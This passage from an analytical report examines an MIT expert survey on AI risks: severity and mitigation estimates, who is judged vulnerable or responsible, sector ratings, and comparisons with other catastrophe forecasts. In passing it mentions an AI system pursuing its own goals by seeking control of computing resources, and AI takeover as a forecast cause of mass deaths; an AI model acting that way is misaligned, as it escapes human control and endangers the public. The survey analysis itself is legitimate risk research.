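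Some of the 34 raters may have rated environmental risk as a whole instead of AI's share of it, which would give a much higher number. One panelist wrote that environmental risk "was already severe without AI" and that AI adds significantly to it. Others may have expected $100 billion in costs from strained power grids, water shortages and carbon emissions, which is far easier to imagine than ecological collapse. Neither interpretation makes the concern foolish, but the 17% shouldn't be taken as an expert forecast that data centres will cause such a collapse.

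### The panel's top concerns

In the survey's last question, panelists picked the three categories from the full list that most concerned them "about causing harm over the next 5 years". They did not rank the three.

| Risk category | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
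| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Saeri and colleagues say that all 272 experts took part in this item, but no whole number of people out of 272 rounds to the reported 21.6%. All five figures fit a group of 213, with 57 choosing weapons and cyberattacks and 46 choosing each of the last two. Since 214 people finished all three rounds, the percentages probably describe those who were still answering in November. The difference hardly affects the result, but the item may not represent the whole panel, although its description suggests that it does.

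The experts' choices were widely scattered. If everyone had named three categories and the choices had been spread evenly, 12.5% of respondents would have chosen each category. Just over a quarter chose the most popular one, only about twice that share. If 213 is the right number of respondents, the first and fifth categories were 11 people apart.

Weapons, power and dangerous capabilities are on both this list and the list of the five risks with the highest mean severity. This list also includes disinformation and loss of consensus reality, in place of competitive dynamics and false information. The panel as a whole seems to have worried more about deliberate propaganda and the loss of shared facts than about AI's unintentional errors, although the people who rated false information gave it one of the highest severity scores.

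The reasons panelists gave suggest that they interpreted the question differently. One left out very likely risks that governments and companies would probably deal with soon, such as data leaks, and chose ones that would be hard to reverse. Another chose loss of human agency because they expected people to neglect it while there was still time to prevent the worst. A third chose biased decisions, scams and misinformation because they were already happening. A fourth chose privacy and security because failures there make many other harms possible.

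These are all good reasons to be concerned, but they lead even people who agree on how severe each risk is to make different lists. The item may be a better guide than the severity scores to what experts want others to pay attention to, but it is a poor check on whether those scores are correct.

### What the experts expected mitigation to achieve

Under pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell in every category, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The median fall was 0.44, equivalent to an expert moving 44 of their 100 points down one level. The five highest-scoring categories would still average between 2.9 and 3.1, close to "substantial" harm.

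The experts almost certainly expected mitigation to reduce severe and substantial harm as well as catastrophes. For dangerous capabilities, the probability they gave to a catastrophic outcome fell by almost ten percentage points. If all those points had moved down two levels, to substantial harm, mean severity would have fallen by only about 0.2, which is only part of the improvement they expected.

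Some panelists thought mitigation would help mainly with the worst outcomes. One who rated privacy risks expected limits on data storage and better access controls to make the biggest breaches less likely, but thought substantial breaches would stay common because more people would be using AI. Another, who rated loss of human agency, cut the catastrophic probability from 10% to 5%, reasoning that cheap measures such as labels on AI content would make harm less frequent but would seldom stop people from gradually handing over control.

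The catastrophic probability fell below 10% for competitive dynamics, AI pursuing its own goals and false information, but stayed above 10% for five other categories, as the table shows. PPC Land describes these five as risks that "no amount of reasonable effort fully fixes", and argues that they persist because they come from market structure and geopolitics more than from technical problems.

That fits inequality and power centralization fairly well. Saeri and colleagues also blame the economics of computing power and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. They cite an argument that ordinary people have influence partly because economies and states need their labour, and could lose some of it if AI replaces them. Safety filters on a model would do nothing about this, and MIT suggests competition policy and labour protections may be necessary.

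The explanation is less convincing for dangerous capabilities and weapons. Their probabilities fell by nine or ten points, among the largest drops Saeri and colleagues report, and stayed above 10% mainly because they started above 20%. If dangerous capabilities had started at 17%, the same relative drop would have taken it to about 9.5%, and it would not have seemed resistant to mitigation.

The five risks above 10% are also only slightly above it. All are at 11% or 12%, and AI pursuing its own goals is close behind at 9%. If the answers for dangerous capabilities under mitigation were about as spread out as those for false information under business as usual, the 95% interval would be roughly 8% to 16%. For environmental harm, which had 34 raters, it would be about 5% to 19%. On these assumptions, none of the five would be clearly above 10%.

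### Why a larger fall doesn't show an easier problem

Between the two scenarios, the figure for competitive dynamics fell by nearly ten points and the figure for environmental harm by five. Saeri and colleagues warn against using these differences to decide where to spend money. They suggest that the larger falls could mean that experts thought those risks easier to reduce, that work on them had already begun, or that higher numbers have further to fall, and they say the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with their own definitions, because existing efforts belong in the business-as-usual scenario, where they should have lowered the starting figure.

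Categories that start with a higher probability have more room to fall, and comparing percentage falls partly corrects for this. Seven categories in the table have exact figures for both scenarios, and in five of them the probability fell by between 39% and 47%. These five include weapons, false information and AI pursuing its own goals, which have little in common as policy problems. The falls in mean severity were just as uniform. Across all 24 categories, from offensive chatbots to autonomous weapons, the largest was only 0.17 points bigger than the smallest.

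It seems more likely that many experts applied a rough discount for "some mitigation" without working out what it would do for each risk than that pragmatic measures would work about equally well against all of them. One panelist who suspected this noticed that their own answers for overreliance had shifted by about five percentage points, and asked how much cognitive bias there was in "suggesting a shift of a round number like 5-10%".

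The same people answered for both scenarios, which makes a discount of this kind more likely. After estimating the harm without extra safeguards, an expert can see that the estimate with them ought to be lower. Saeri and colleagues tested the difference between each expert's paired answers and found a significant fall in all 24 categories, even after correcting for the number of tests. The effects were large, meaning that experts who lowered their scores heavily outweighed those who raised them. These results rule out chance, but they don't show whether the experts had evidence that mitigation works or lowered their scores because the question implied that they should.

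The scenario's vagueness is a bigger problem, because experts imagined very different policies for different risks. One expert rating dangerous capabilities assumed controls on computing power, compulsory testing before release, and limits that apply once a model reaches certain abilities. An expert rating the risk of AI pursuing its own goals thought much of the benefit would come from slowing AI progress and forcing laboratories to adopt basic security. For toxic content, another expert imagined better filters, labels on synthetic media, and pressure from advertisers.

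Some experts who rated economic risks took "pragmatic" to exclude the measures most likely to work. One wrote that such mitigations "target safety, not competition" and that antitrust cases move slowly. Another thought that only regulation on an unprecedented scale could reverse the concentration of wealth in AI companies, not "small scale pragmatic tinkering". An expert who rated overreliance objected to the term "cost-effective" in the definition, arguing that the nuclear industry does not economize on safety and that AI shouldn't either.

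Differences between categories therefore partly reflect the policies experts assumed for each. For dangerous capabilities, they may have included drastic steps such as compulsory testing and a slowdown in AI development, while leaving out redistribution and the break-up of large companies for power centralization. That would help explain why power centralization fell less, but it wouldn't show that this risk is harder to reduce. If a government used equally strong measures on both, power centralization might fall more.

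Competitive dynamics had the largest relative fall, at 58%. One expert suggested that AI developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another, set minimum standards and share safety research, with some prompting from the government. The expert thought that developers would want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the public backlash, and that a little coordination would help a lot. They were less sure about rivalry between countries.

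But the pragmatic scenario removes much of this risk by assumption. A race is dangerous because competitors won't spend time and money on safety while their rivals press ahead, and the scenario assumes that organizations and governments do make an effort on safety. The fall to 7% may mean only that a race is much less dangerous when everyone takes reasonable care. The scenario doesn't address how to get them to take that care, which is the difficult part.

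Researchers could learn more from a future survey by asking how much a specific measure, such as compulsory testing by outsiders before release, would reduce each risk. Giving each scenario to a different half of the panel would also prevent experts from adjusting their second answer to fit their first.

### Which scenario has the world followed?

The business-as-usual scenario, taken literally, stopped applying soon after the survey, because governments and companies have since added measures aimed at AI. It is harder to tell whether those measures are enough to match the pragmatic scenario.

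Several of the most prominent measures were not really new. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, during the month of the first round, and it took effect in January 2026. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. A panelist could have counted it as an existing law when revising answers in November, but not when answering in early September.

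The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI also came before the survey, applying from August 2025 according to PPC Land's timeline. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The law had set that date in advance, so an expert could reasonably have included enforcement in business as usual.

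Under the law as it stood in 2025, Europe's rules for high-risk uses of AI were due in August 2026, but on 7 May the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2027. Experts who assumed that Europe would carry out the whole law on schedule were therefore imagining a safer world than the actual one.

An Illinois law is a clearer example of a new measure. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits don't begin until 2028, more than two years into the survey's five-year period.

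AI companies have also delayed models. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Both decisions set the companies back, and the experts who worried about racing thought competition would prevent this kind of restraint.

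Voluntary measures may still have little effect on the overall risk. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that Anthropic's pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Companies can also abandon voluntary measures. As an example of how self-regulation may fail, Saeri and colleagues cite a 2026 report in Time that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge.

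Most of these measures apply to the companies that build the most powerful models. They are relevant to the risks from dangerous capabilities, from weapons and cyberattacks, and from AI pursuing its own goals, and for those risks the world is now somewhere between the two scenarios. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about 17%, halfway between the panel's two figures. The panelist who imagined controls on computing power and compulsory testing would probably stay closer to 21.5%, because laws that mainly require companies to publish their plans and report accidents are much weaker.

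These measures do little about electricity use, unemployment or the concentration of wealth, so the business-as-usual estimates are still more relevant for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

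## Who is judged vulnerable and who responsible

The panel held general-purpose developers and governance actors most responsible for dealing with AI risks, but judged users and affected stakeholders most vulnerable to them. MIT calls this difference "a responsibility gap" and concludes that AI needs rules and people to enforce them, though that conclusion depends on more than the ratings.

### Seven actors and two ratings

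Saeri and colleagues adapted their list of seven actors from US and Australian government standards. Using AI to read X-rays in a hospital could involve all seven. The company that trained the underlying model is a general-purpose developer, and the firm that turned it into a radiology product is a specialized developer. A company that supplies the computing power or the data is an infrastructure provider. The hospital is the deployer, the radiologist is the user, and the patient is an affected stakeholder. The agency that regulates medical devices and any body that writes technical standards are governance actors.

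For each category they knew, panelists rated every actor's vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5. Vulnerability has two parts. Exposure is how much an actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems. Sensitivity is how much harm the actor would suffer, directly or indirectly, if the risk materialized.

Responsibility has three parts:

- Obligation is how far the actor should take the lead in addressing the risk.
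- Capability is how far it has the specialized skills and resources to do so.
- Causal influence is how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

Panelists gave a single rating for responsibility, so a company that causes a problem it can't fix could get the same rating as a government that can fix a problem it didn't cause. Saeri and colleagues' formal definition of causal influence covers actors who contribute to the harm, but their introduction describes an actor whose failure to act allows the harm to happen. A regulator might score low under the formal definition and high under the description in the introduction.

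The table gives the typical range of median ratings across the risk categories. A dash marks ratings that Saeri and colleagues show only in charts, without giving a clear range in the text.

| Actor | Median vulnerability | Median responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developers | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Specialized developers | 3–4 | – |
| Deployers | – | – |
| Infrastructure providers | 2 | – |
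| Governance actors | – | 4–5 |
| Users | 4–5 | 3 or lower |
| Affected stakeholders | 4–5 | 2–3 |

On the vulnerability scale, 2 means "minimally", 3 "moderately", 4 "highly" and 5 "extremely" vulnerable. The responsibility scale is similar but ends at "primarily responsible". Panelists rated each actor separately, so they could rate several as primarily responsible for the same risk.

The experts judged infrastructure providers the least vulnerable actor, except to environmental harm, weapons and cyberattacks, AI security vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. One panelist added AI pursuing its own goals to these exceptions, arguing that a system trying to become more powerful would seek control of computing resources.

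Saeri and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the actors with middling responsibility. They say in their results that users had at most moderate responsibility, but in their discussion that deployers, infrastructure providers and users had "moderate to high responsibility across many risks". A few paragraphs before that, they call the responsibility of infrastructure providers comparatively low. The ratings for developers and governments are much clearer.

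### Disagreement about what "vulnerable" means

Some panelists applied the definitions differently from the researchers. One rater of AI security vulnerabilities argued that attacks harm users but that only developers and deployers are exposed to them. Under the survey's definition, users are exposed because they interact with AI systems. Another panelist asked for an extra actor category to cover people such as a loan applicant whom a biased system turns down. Such people already belong to the affected stakeholder category, which the panelist had apparently misunderstood.

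Panelists also disagreed about whether the people who build and govern AI are safer than everyone else. One who rated disinformation thought programmers, chief executives and ministers were as easy to manipulate as ordinary users. One who rated governance failure said that every AI company's employees are at risk from other companies' recklessness. Another objected that governance actors can't be vulnerable to governance failure, because they "just failed in their jobs".

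These arguments matter most for catastrophes. A pandemic would kill AI developers as well as their customers, while developers can more easily avoid smaller harms, such as a leaked address. The survey's median ratings combine both kinds of harm.

### The consensus rule

For the vulnerability and responsibility ratings, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median. They also required a minimum share of answers to be exactly on the median, which they give as more than 60% in the methods section but more than 50% in the supplementary notes. The chart captions mention only the 90% condition.

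Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and less about who falls in the middle of the scale. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the actor ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

Part of that difference may come from the rule itself. If the median is 5, more than half of the panelists must have answered 5, because no higher answer exists, so the rating always passes the 50% version of the second condition. A rating with a median of 3 can fail both versions even when everyone is within one point of the median. For example, if 30 people answer 2, 45 answer 3 and 25 answer 4, the rating fails because only 45% chose 3.

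A median near the middle of the scale can also result from disagreement. If half of a panel thinks an actor is barely vulnerable and the other half thinks it is extremely vulnerable, the median may be near 3 even though few people hold a moderate view. The low rate of consensus for actors with medians in the middle is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that moderate vulnerability is especially hard to judge.

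The feedback between rounds may have increased agreement too. After reading other comments, one panelist raised the education sector's vulnerability to multi-agent risks by two points, from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable. This change looks more like persuasion than conformity, because the panelist gave reasons for it, including the number of AI tools schools use and the sensitive records they keep.

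### The most vulnerable sectors

Panelists also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors, which the researchers adapted from the official classification of North American industries. They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable overall.

The information sector covers publishing, film, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Panelists rated it highly or extremely vulnerable to disinformation and loss of privacy, unsurprisingly, since these businesses handle content and personal data. The paper's conclusion and MIT Sloan's press release both call the sector "information technology", which could mislead, because the survey puts IT consultants under professional services and newspapers under information.

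Finance covers banks, insurers, investment firms and payment processors. Its high ratings were for fraud, AI security vulnerabilities and AI system failures. Criminals can attack a bank directly, and regulators may penalize it when its own AI goes wrong. Burnham adds that failures in finance can spread to the rest of the economy.

Panelists judged national security most vulnerable to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks. The survey defined this sector as the armed forces, but some panelists seem to have had the security of the whole country in mind. One called it a domain where AI failures could have "cascading geopolitical consequences". The survey placed police and courts under public administration, and power companies in the same sector as shops and warehouses. An attack on the electricity grid would therefore be a national security problem in the ordinary sense but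 would directly hit a different sector.

Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Accommodation and food, arts and entertainment, and the combined sector for farming, mining, construction and manufacturing typically had medians of 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues attribute these lower ratings to the more limited use of AI in those industries.

A rating for a broad sector can miss vulnerable organizations within it. "Accommodation, food, and other services" includes hotels and hair salons, but also charities and religious groups. One panelist wanted a higher rating for the sector because of a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which compromised the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. Another thought the panel had underrated real estate, where large payments pass between strangers, and where fraudsters have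 sold houses they didn't own.

For a manager, the ratings for particular risks are more useful than the overall ranking. A hospital ranking below a bank doesn't make patient privacy less urgent. MIT also notes that many sectors face the same risks, so the two may be able to use some of the same defences.

### The case for holding users or deployers responsible

Most panelists put responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI because these developers make the early design decisions that affect everything built on their models. One panelist compared AI companies to social media platforms, saying that individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation but the platforms are the best place to intervene. Saeri and colleagues add that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in the model can reduce several risks at once.

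A panelist who rated discrimination disagreed, arguing that the user of a general-purpose AI must at some point be more responsible than the developer. The panelist compared developers to knife-makers. If the law held knife-makers more responsible for stabbings than the attackers, the makers would eventually produce only blunt knives, which would be useless to cooks, and attackers would use clubs instead. The panelist thought that a general-purpose AI likewise can't be made harmless without losing its usefulness.

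The comparison with knife-makers is a good argument about deliberate misuse, but it fits discrimination poorly. An attacker knows what a knife will do, whereas an employer may not know that a recruitment tool marks down qualified women. Developers also have more control over their products than knife-makers do. A company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns and close an account. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download loses most of that control, so the comparison is closer in that case.

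Other panelists wanted to hold deployers responsible. One with experience on the deployer's side argued that privacy depends mainly on what deployers do with data. A bank that offers an AI assistant decides which customer records the assistant can read, how long to keep conversations, and whether its contract lets the developer train on them. The developer often doesn't know which records are sensitive or what the bank has promised its customers. The panelist concluded that whoever controls the data and deals directly with the people it describes should be responsible.

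One expert who rated overreliance observed that firms deploying AI can ignore a developer's safeguards, even effective ones, and often have reasons to do so. An expert who rated inequality and unemployment argued that the duty to protect call-centre workers falls on the operators who replace them, not on chatbot makers, just as makers of solar cells are not responsible for coal miners' jobs.

The solar-cell argument is weaker if AI replaces workers in many industries at once. A call centre can retrain its staff for other work, but it can't do much if that work is disappearing too. In that case, governments are better placed to help than any single employer.

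Some of the disagreement about developers and deployers may arise because the biggest AI companies are both, since they train models and run chatbots that use them. A panelist who rated loss of consensus reality pointed this out, naming OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The panelist thought these companies could do much more about the problem as deployers, for example by limiting access for vulnerable people, than by changing how they train their models. High ratings for "developers" may therefore include responsibility for decisions these companies make as deployers.

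The experts also disagreed about how responsible infrastructure providers are. One didn't see how providers could be responsible for discrimination without intruding on customers' privacy. Another replied that providers choose which models to offer and what to charge for bias checks, and that many developers simply switch on a provider's bias-detection tool and trust it. Saeri and colleagues concede that they put suppliers of data and of computing power in one category, though the two have different responsibilities, so the two experts may have been thinking of different businesses.

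### Regulators and judges

One panelist who rated fraud and scams gave governance actors only minimal responsibility. The panelist argued that saying regulators are responsible for AI risks is like saying that "judges are responsible for crimes ...". A judge's job is to hold criminals responsible. If regulators were responsible for the harm, someone would have to regulate them, and then someone else would have to regulate that regulator.

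The comparison works for causal influence, since a regulator doesn't commit fraud. It works less well for the other parts of the definition. The survey's governance actors include both lawmakers and enforcers, and a parliament that never outlaws something is in a different position from a judge who can only apply existing law. Voters, courts and auditors also hold governments to account already, however imperfectly, so the worry about an endless chain of regulators isn't decisive.

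Another panelist, who rated the risk of unequal performance, raised governance actors to "highly responsible" on reflection, because only they can set and enforce binding standards. A panelist who rated the risk of AI pursuing its own goals similarly reasoned that only governance actors can effectively calm a race between developers, especially an international one. The judge argument is compatible with both points. The panelist who made it agreed that governments should require other actors to deal with the risk, but didn't count that as being responsible for the risk.

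Responsibility can also depend on how a company behaves. One expert who rated governance failure thought AI firms bear far more responsibility if they lobby against regulation. A single rating for all developers can't distinguish a company that supports safety rules from one that works to defeat them.

Saeri and colleagues favour leaving the main responsibility with governance actors and developers of general-purpose AI, and treating everyone else as extra protection. A deployer may then catch a problem that a developer missed, but dividing responsibility can also leave gaps. For example, if a hospital assumes that a radiology firm tested an AI system on patients like the hospital's own, and the firm assumes that the hospital will do it, neither runs the test.

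### Does the gap create moral hazard?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the consequences. In their introduction, Saeri and colleagues say that a mismatch between those who are vulnerable to a risk and those best placed to reduce it "constitutes a form of moral hazard". Their own examples show that this conclusion is too hasty.

Airline passengers can't protect themselves from a badly designed wing, and patients can't test a drug before they take it. In both cases, engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main responsibility for safety, and it would be unreasonable to expect passengers to inspect the wings. The arrangement works because manufacturers must meet safety standards and can face penalties or lawsuits when they fail, so they also bear some of the losses when passengers are harmed.

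Suppose a safety test would cost an AI developer $50 million and prevent an expected $200 million of harm to other people. The test is worth doing for society, but a developer motivated purely by money will run it only if it expects to pay for more than a quarter of the harm through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Moral hazard therefore depends on how much of the harm the developer pays for, which the survey didn't cover.

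The vulnerability ratings suggest that developers would bear some of the harm themselves. General-purpose developers typically had medians of 3 or 4, only about a point below users, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to liability, damage to reputation and action by regulators. The same pressures would discourage a company from taking excessive risks. One panelist who raised some developers' ratings for false information expected lawsuits, and thought that fines and bans in places such as the European Union could matter to companies without being "game breaking".

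The argument for moral hazard instead depends on these pressures being too weak. Saeri and colleagues say that the mechanisms other industries rely on are "nascent or absent" for AI, but they don't measure how strong those mechanisms are in AI or any other industry. TechTarget offers some support, reporting that most AI governance frameworks are voluntary or consist of broad principles, with limited enforcement, whereas aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals have mandatory safety testing and slow releases. "Absent" is now too strong, given the new laws in Europe and several US states, but a law that mainly requires companies to publish safety plans won't make them pay for much of the harm they cause.

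The argument is most convincing for catastrophes. A company can't pay more than it owns, so one worth $50 billion that causes a $500 billion disaster escapes at least 90% of the cost even if the courts work perfectly. One panelist noted that in the extreme case, human extinction, nobody would be left to hold a developer liable, while the profits from automating the economy could be worth trillions of dollars. Compulsory insurance, which Saeri and colleagues suggest, would help with moderately large losses but much less with losses that no insurer could cover.

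Competition is a separate problem, although the paper discusses the two together. Even a developer that would suffer badly in a disaster might keep racing if it expected a rival to build the same dangerous system anyway. Slattery told MIT Sloan that competition gives companies and governments limited incentives to slow down, and that laws, treaties and other collective action may become necessary. Making one company pay for its accidents wouldn't solve this if its rivals operated in countries with weaker rules.

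Governments may also fail at the same time as developers. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition tempts companies to press for weaker regulation, and a panelist observed that political change can shift the priorities of a public AI institute. The panel assigned high responsibility to both governments and developers, but that provides little protection if the same competition weakens both.

The high vulnerability ratings for users and affected stakeholders add little to the argument about moral hazard. If developers paid for every loss they caused, the moral hazard would be gone, but the public would still be vulnerable and the survey could produce the same ratings. Data on court awards, insurance terms and the size of fines would test the argument better than more vulnerability ratings.

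### What experts can say about who should act

Saeri and colleagues recognize that experts disagree about vulnerability and responsibility for different reasons. Better evidence could in principle settle who is exposed to a risk, but disagreement about responsibility is "largely normative", meaning it concerns what people ought to do. More data wouldn't settle whether a cloud company should answer for harm that its customers' AI agents cause, because the answer depends partly on how much weight one gives distant causes.

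The panel's expertise is still useful for the factual parts of responsibility. Specialists may well know whether a developer can remove a dangerous ability from a model, or whether only the deployer can see the data that leaks. These facts matter because there is little point in giving a duty to an actor that can't carry it out, but they don't determine who should pay when several actors could prevent the same harm.

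AI specialists have no special authority on who should bear responsibility. Their agreement shows that many informed people share a view, which a government might reasonably consider, but it doesn't make the view correct. The choice of panel could also affect the result, because few panelists worked for governments or frontier AI companies, the groups to which the panel assigned most of the responsibility. The survey also didn't include the general public, whose views matter when a society decides who should bear a burden.

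A future survey could ask about obligation, capability and causal influence separately. The panelist who compared regulators to judges might then rate governments 1 for causing fraud and 5 for their ability to make others prevent it, and might turn out to agree with most of the panel.

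## How the estimates compare with other forecasts and with events since

Other groups' estimates of the probability of AI disasters by about 2030 range from 0.01% for the death of a tenth of humanity to 75% for an AI malfunction that kills 100 people or does $1 billion in damage. The MIT panel's highest average, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, falls within that range. Saeri and colleagues describe their averages as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", meaning a factor of ten. The groups were forecasting very different harms, so comparing the raw numbers doesn't establish which group is more worried.

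### Forecasts from before the survey

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. The participants were 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams and wrote out their reasoning, and could win prizes for good explanations. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organizers, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, while the median among 30 AI experts was 0.35%.

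In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is about 800 million people, or 800 times the MIT survey's threshold for deaths. Financial losses did not count, whatever their size.

The median estimate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was a 5% chance of an even worse outcome, such as human extinction, with no deadline. Someone could give that answer and still expect nothing terrible before 2080, so it doesn't imply any particular figure for 2030.

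Saeri and colleagues base their comparison with forecasting platforms on one question from Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter predictions. The question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. In December 2024, 36 forecasters gave this a median probability of 25%. A companion question had a lower threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, and in January 2025 its 135 forecasters gave a median of 75%. Different people answered the two questions, but the threefold difference is a good indication of how much the threshold matters.

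Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, put the risk from AI at 9.7% in October 2024. Its members' comments suggest that they had in mind a million deaths within about ten years, which would make this estimate the closest match to the MIT survey's threshold for deaths. One member gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and a 20% chance if it didn't. Together, those figures give a 40% overall chance of a million deaths. This forecaster counted wars fought with AI as well as misuse and AI takeovers.

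Samotsvety's estimate of 9.7% over ten years comes to about 5% for any five years if the risk is spread evenly. But Samotsvety averaged its members' answers geometrically, which gives high answers less weight than the MIT team's method does. Six of the individual estimates were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Their ordinary mean is about 17%, or about 9% over five years.

### Newer forecasts

The best current figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance and the median superforecaster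 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would be by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These figures are approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

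LEAP also repeated the tournament's question about the death of a tenth of humanity, but under different assumptions about AI progress. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 1% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

The survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported in November 2026 is more recent but hard to compare with any of these, because someone could favour slowing or stopping frontier development whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 50%.

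Well-known individuals also give personal estimates, known in the field as "p(doom)". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Amodei and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people mean extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control, and few attach a date to their estimates. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

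| Who answered | When | Harm | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT panel, on dangerous capabilities | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or a catastrophe of another kind | September 2030 | 21.5% (12% with mitigations) |
| LEAP superforecasters | Mid-2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2031 | About 18% |
| LEAP experts | Mid-2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2031 | About 16% |
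| LEAP experts | Mid-2026 | Death of 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% to 1% |
| Metaculus forecasters | December 2024 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion from an AI malfunction | End of 2031 | 25% |
| Samotsvety | October 2024 | Apparently 1 million deaths | About 2034 | 9.7% |
| Authors of AI papers | 2023 | Human extinction or something similarly bad | No date | 5% |
| Tournament's AI experts | 2022 | Death of 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% |
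| Tournament's superforecasters | 2022 | Death of 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% |

The MIT figures are means, Samotsvety's is a geometric mean, and the rest are medians or calculations from medians.

### How much the definitions explain

The MIT panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the tournament experts' 0.35%. LEAP's experts estimated the chances of both a fairly small disaster and an enormous one, and their figure for the smaller disaster was between 16 and 200 times their figure for the larger one, depending on AI progress. The difference between the tournament's definition and MIT's could therefore easily produce a 60-fold gap between panels with the same view of the future. The MIT figure is also about 2,000 times the superforecasters' 0.01%, and definitions alone probably don't explain that gap.

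LEAP's forecast for a smaller disaster is a harder test of the MIT estimates. It is lower than the MIT survey's 21.5%, although it should be higher if only deaths and financial costs are considered. Any single event that kills a million people or costs $100 billion would count in both surveys, but an event that kills 60 people would count only in LEAP. LEAP also covered AI-driven events of every kind, whereas the 21.5% is for one category out of 24.

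The MIT survey does count some catastrophes that LEAP's question leaves out, such as the global collapse of democracy. But LEAP's experts saw only about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. A global collapse of democracy by 2030 must be much less likely than that, so adding it wouldn't raise their total by much.

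Panelists who added up losses over five years would have had a better reason to give high numbers. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. LEAP's median expert expected this to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Assuming losses follow a straight line between the forecasts, rapid progress would add about $70 billion in losses from 2026 to 2030. That covers only losses reported to the authorities in one country, so the worldwide total would very probably pass $100 billion. For anyone who read the MIT question this way and expected rapid progress, a "catastrophe" was the most likely outcome.

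The surveys also differed in their assumptions about governments. LEAP's experts forecast the harm event based on how they expected the world to develop, and they gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The MIT panel's 21.5% assumes no new measures of that sort. It is fairer to compare LEAP's figure with 17%, the midpoint between the MIT panel's two scenarios, and those two figures are almost the same.

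The rest of the gap could come from the difference between means and medians. If the MIT answers were as skewed as those to the 2023 extinction question, where the mean was about three times the median, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7%, well below LEAP's 16%.

These differences could explain the whole gap for dangerous capabilities alone, but they are less likely to do so for AI as a whole. The MIT panel's implied chance of at least one catastrophe is higher than 21.5% unless all the categories describe the same few events, while LEAP's 16% already covers every category. The MIT panel is probably more pessimistic than LEAP's experts, perhaps by a factor of two to four, though that guess depends heavily on how much the categories overlap.

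### "Within an order of magnitude"

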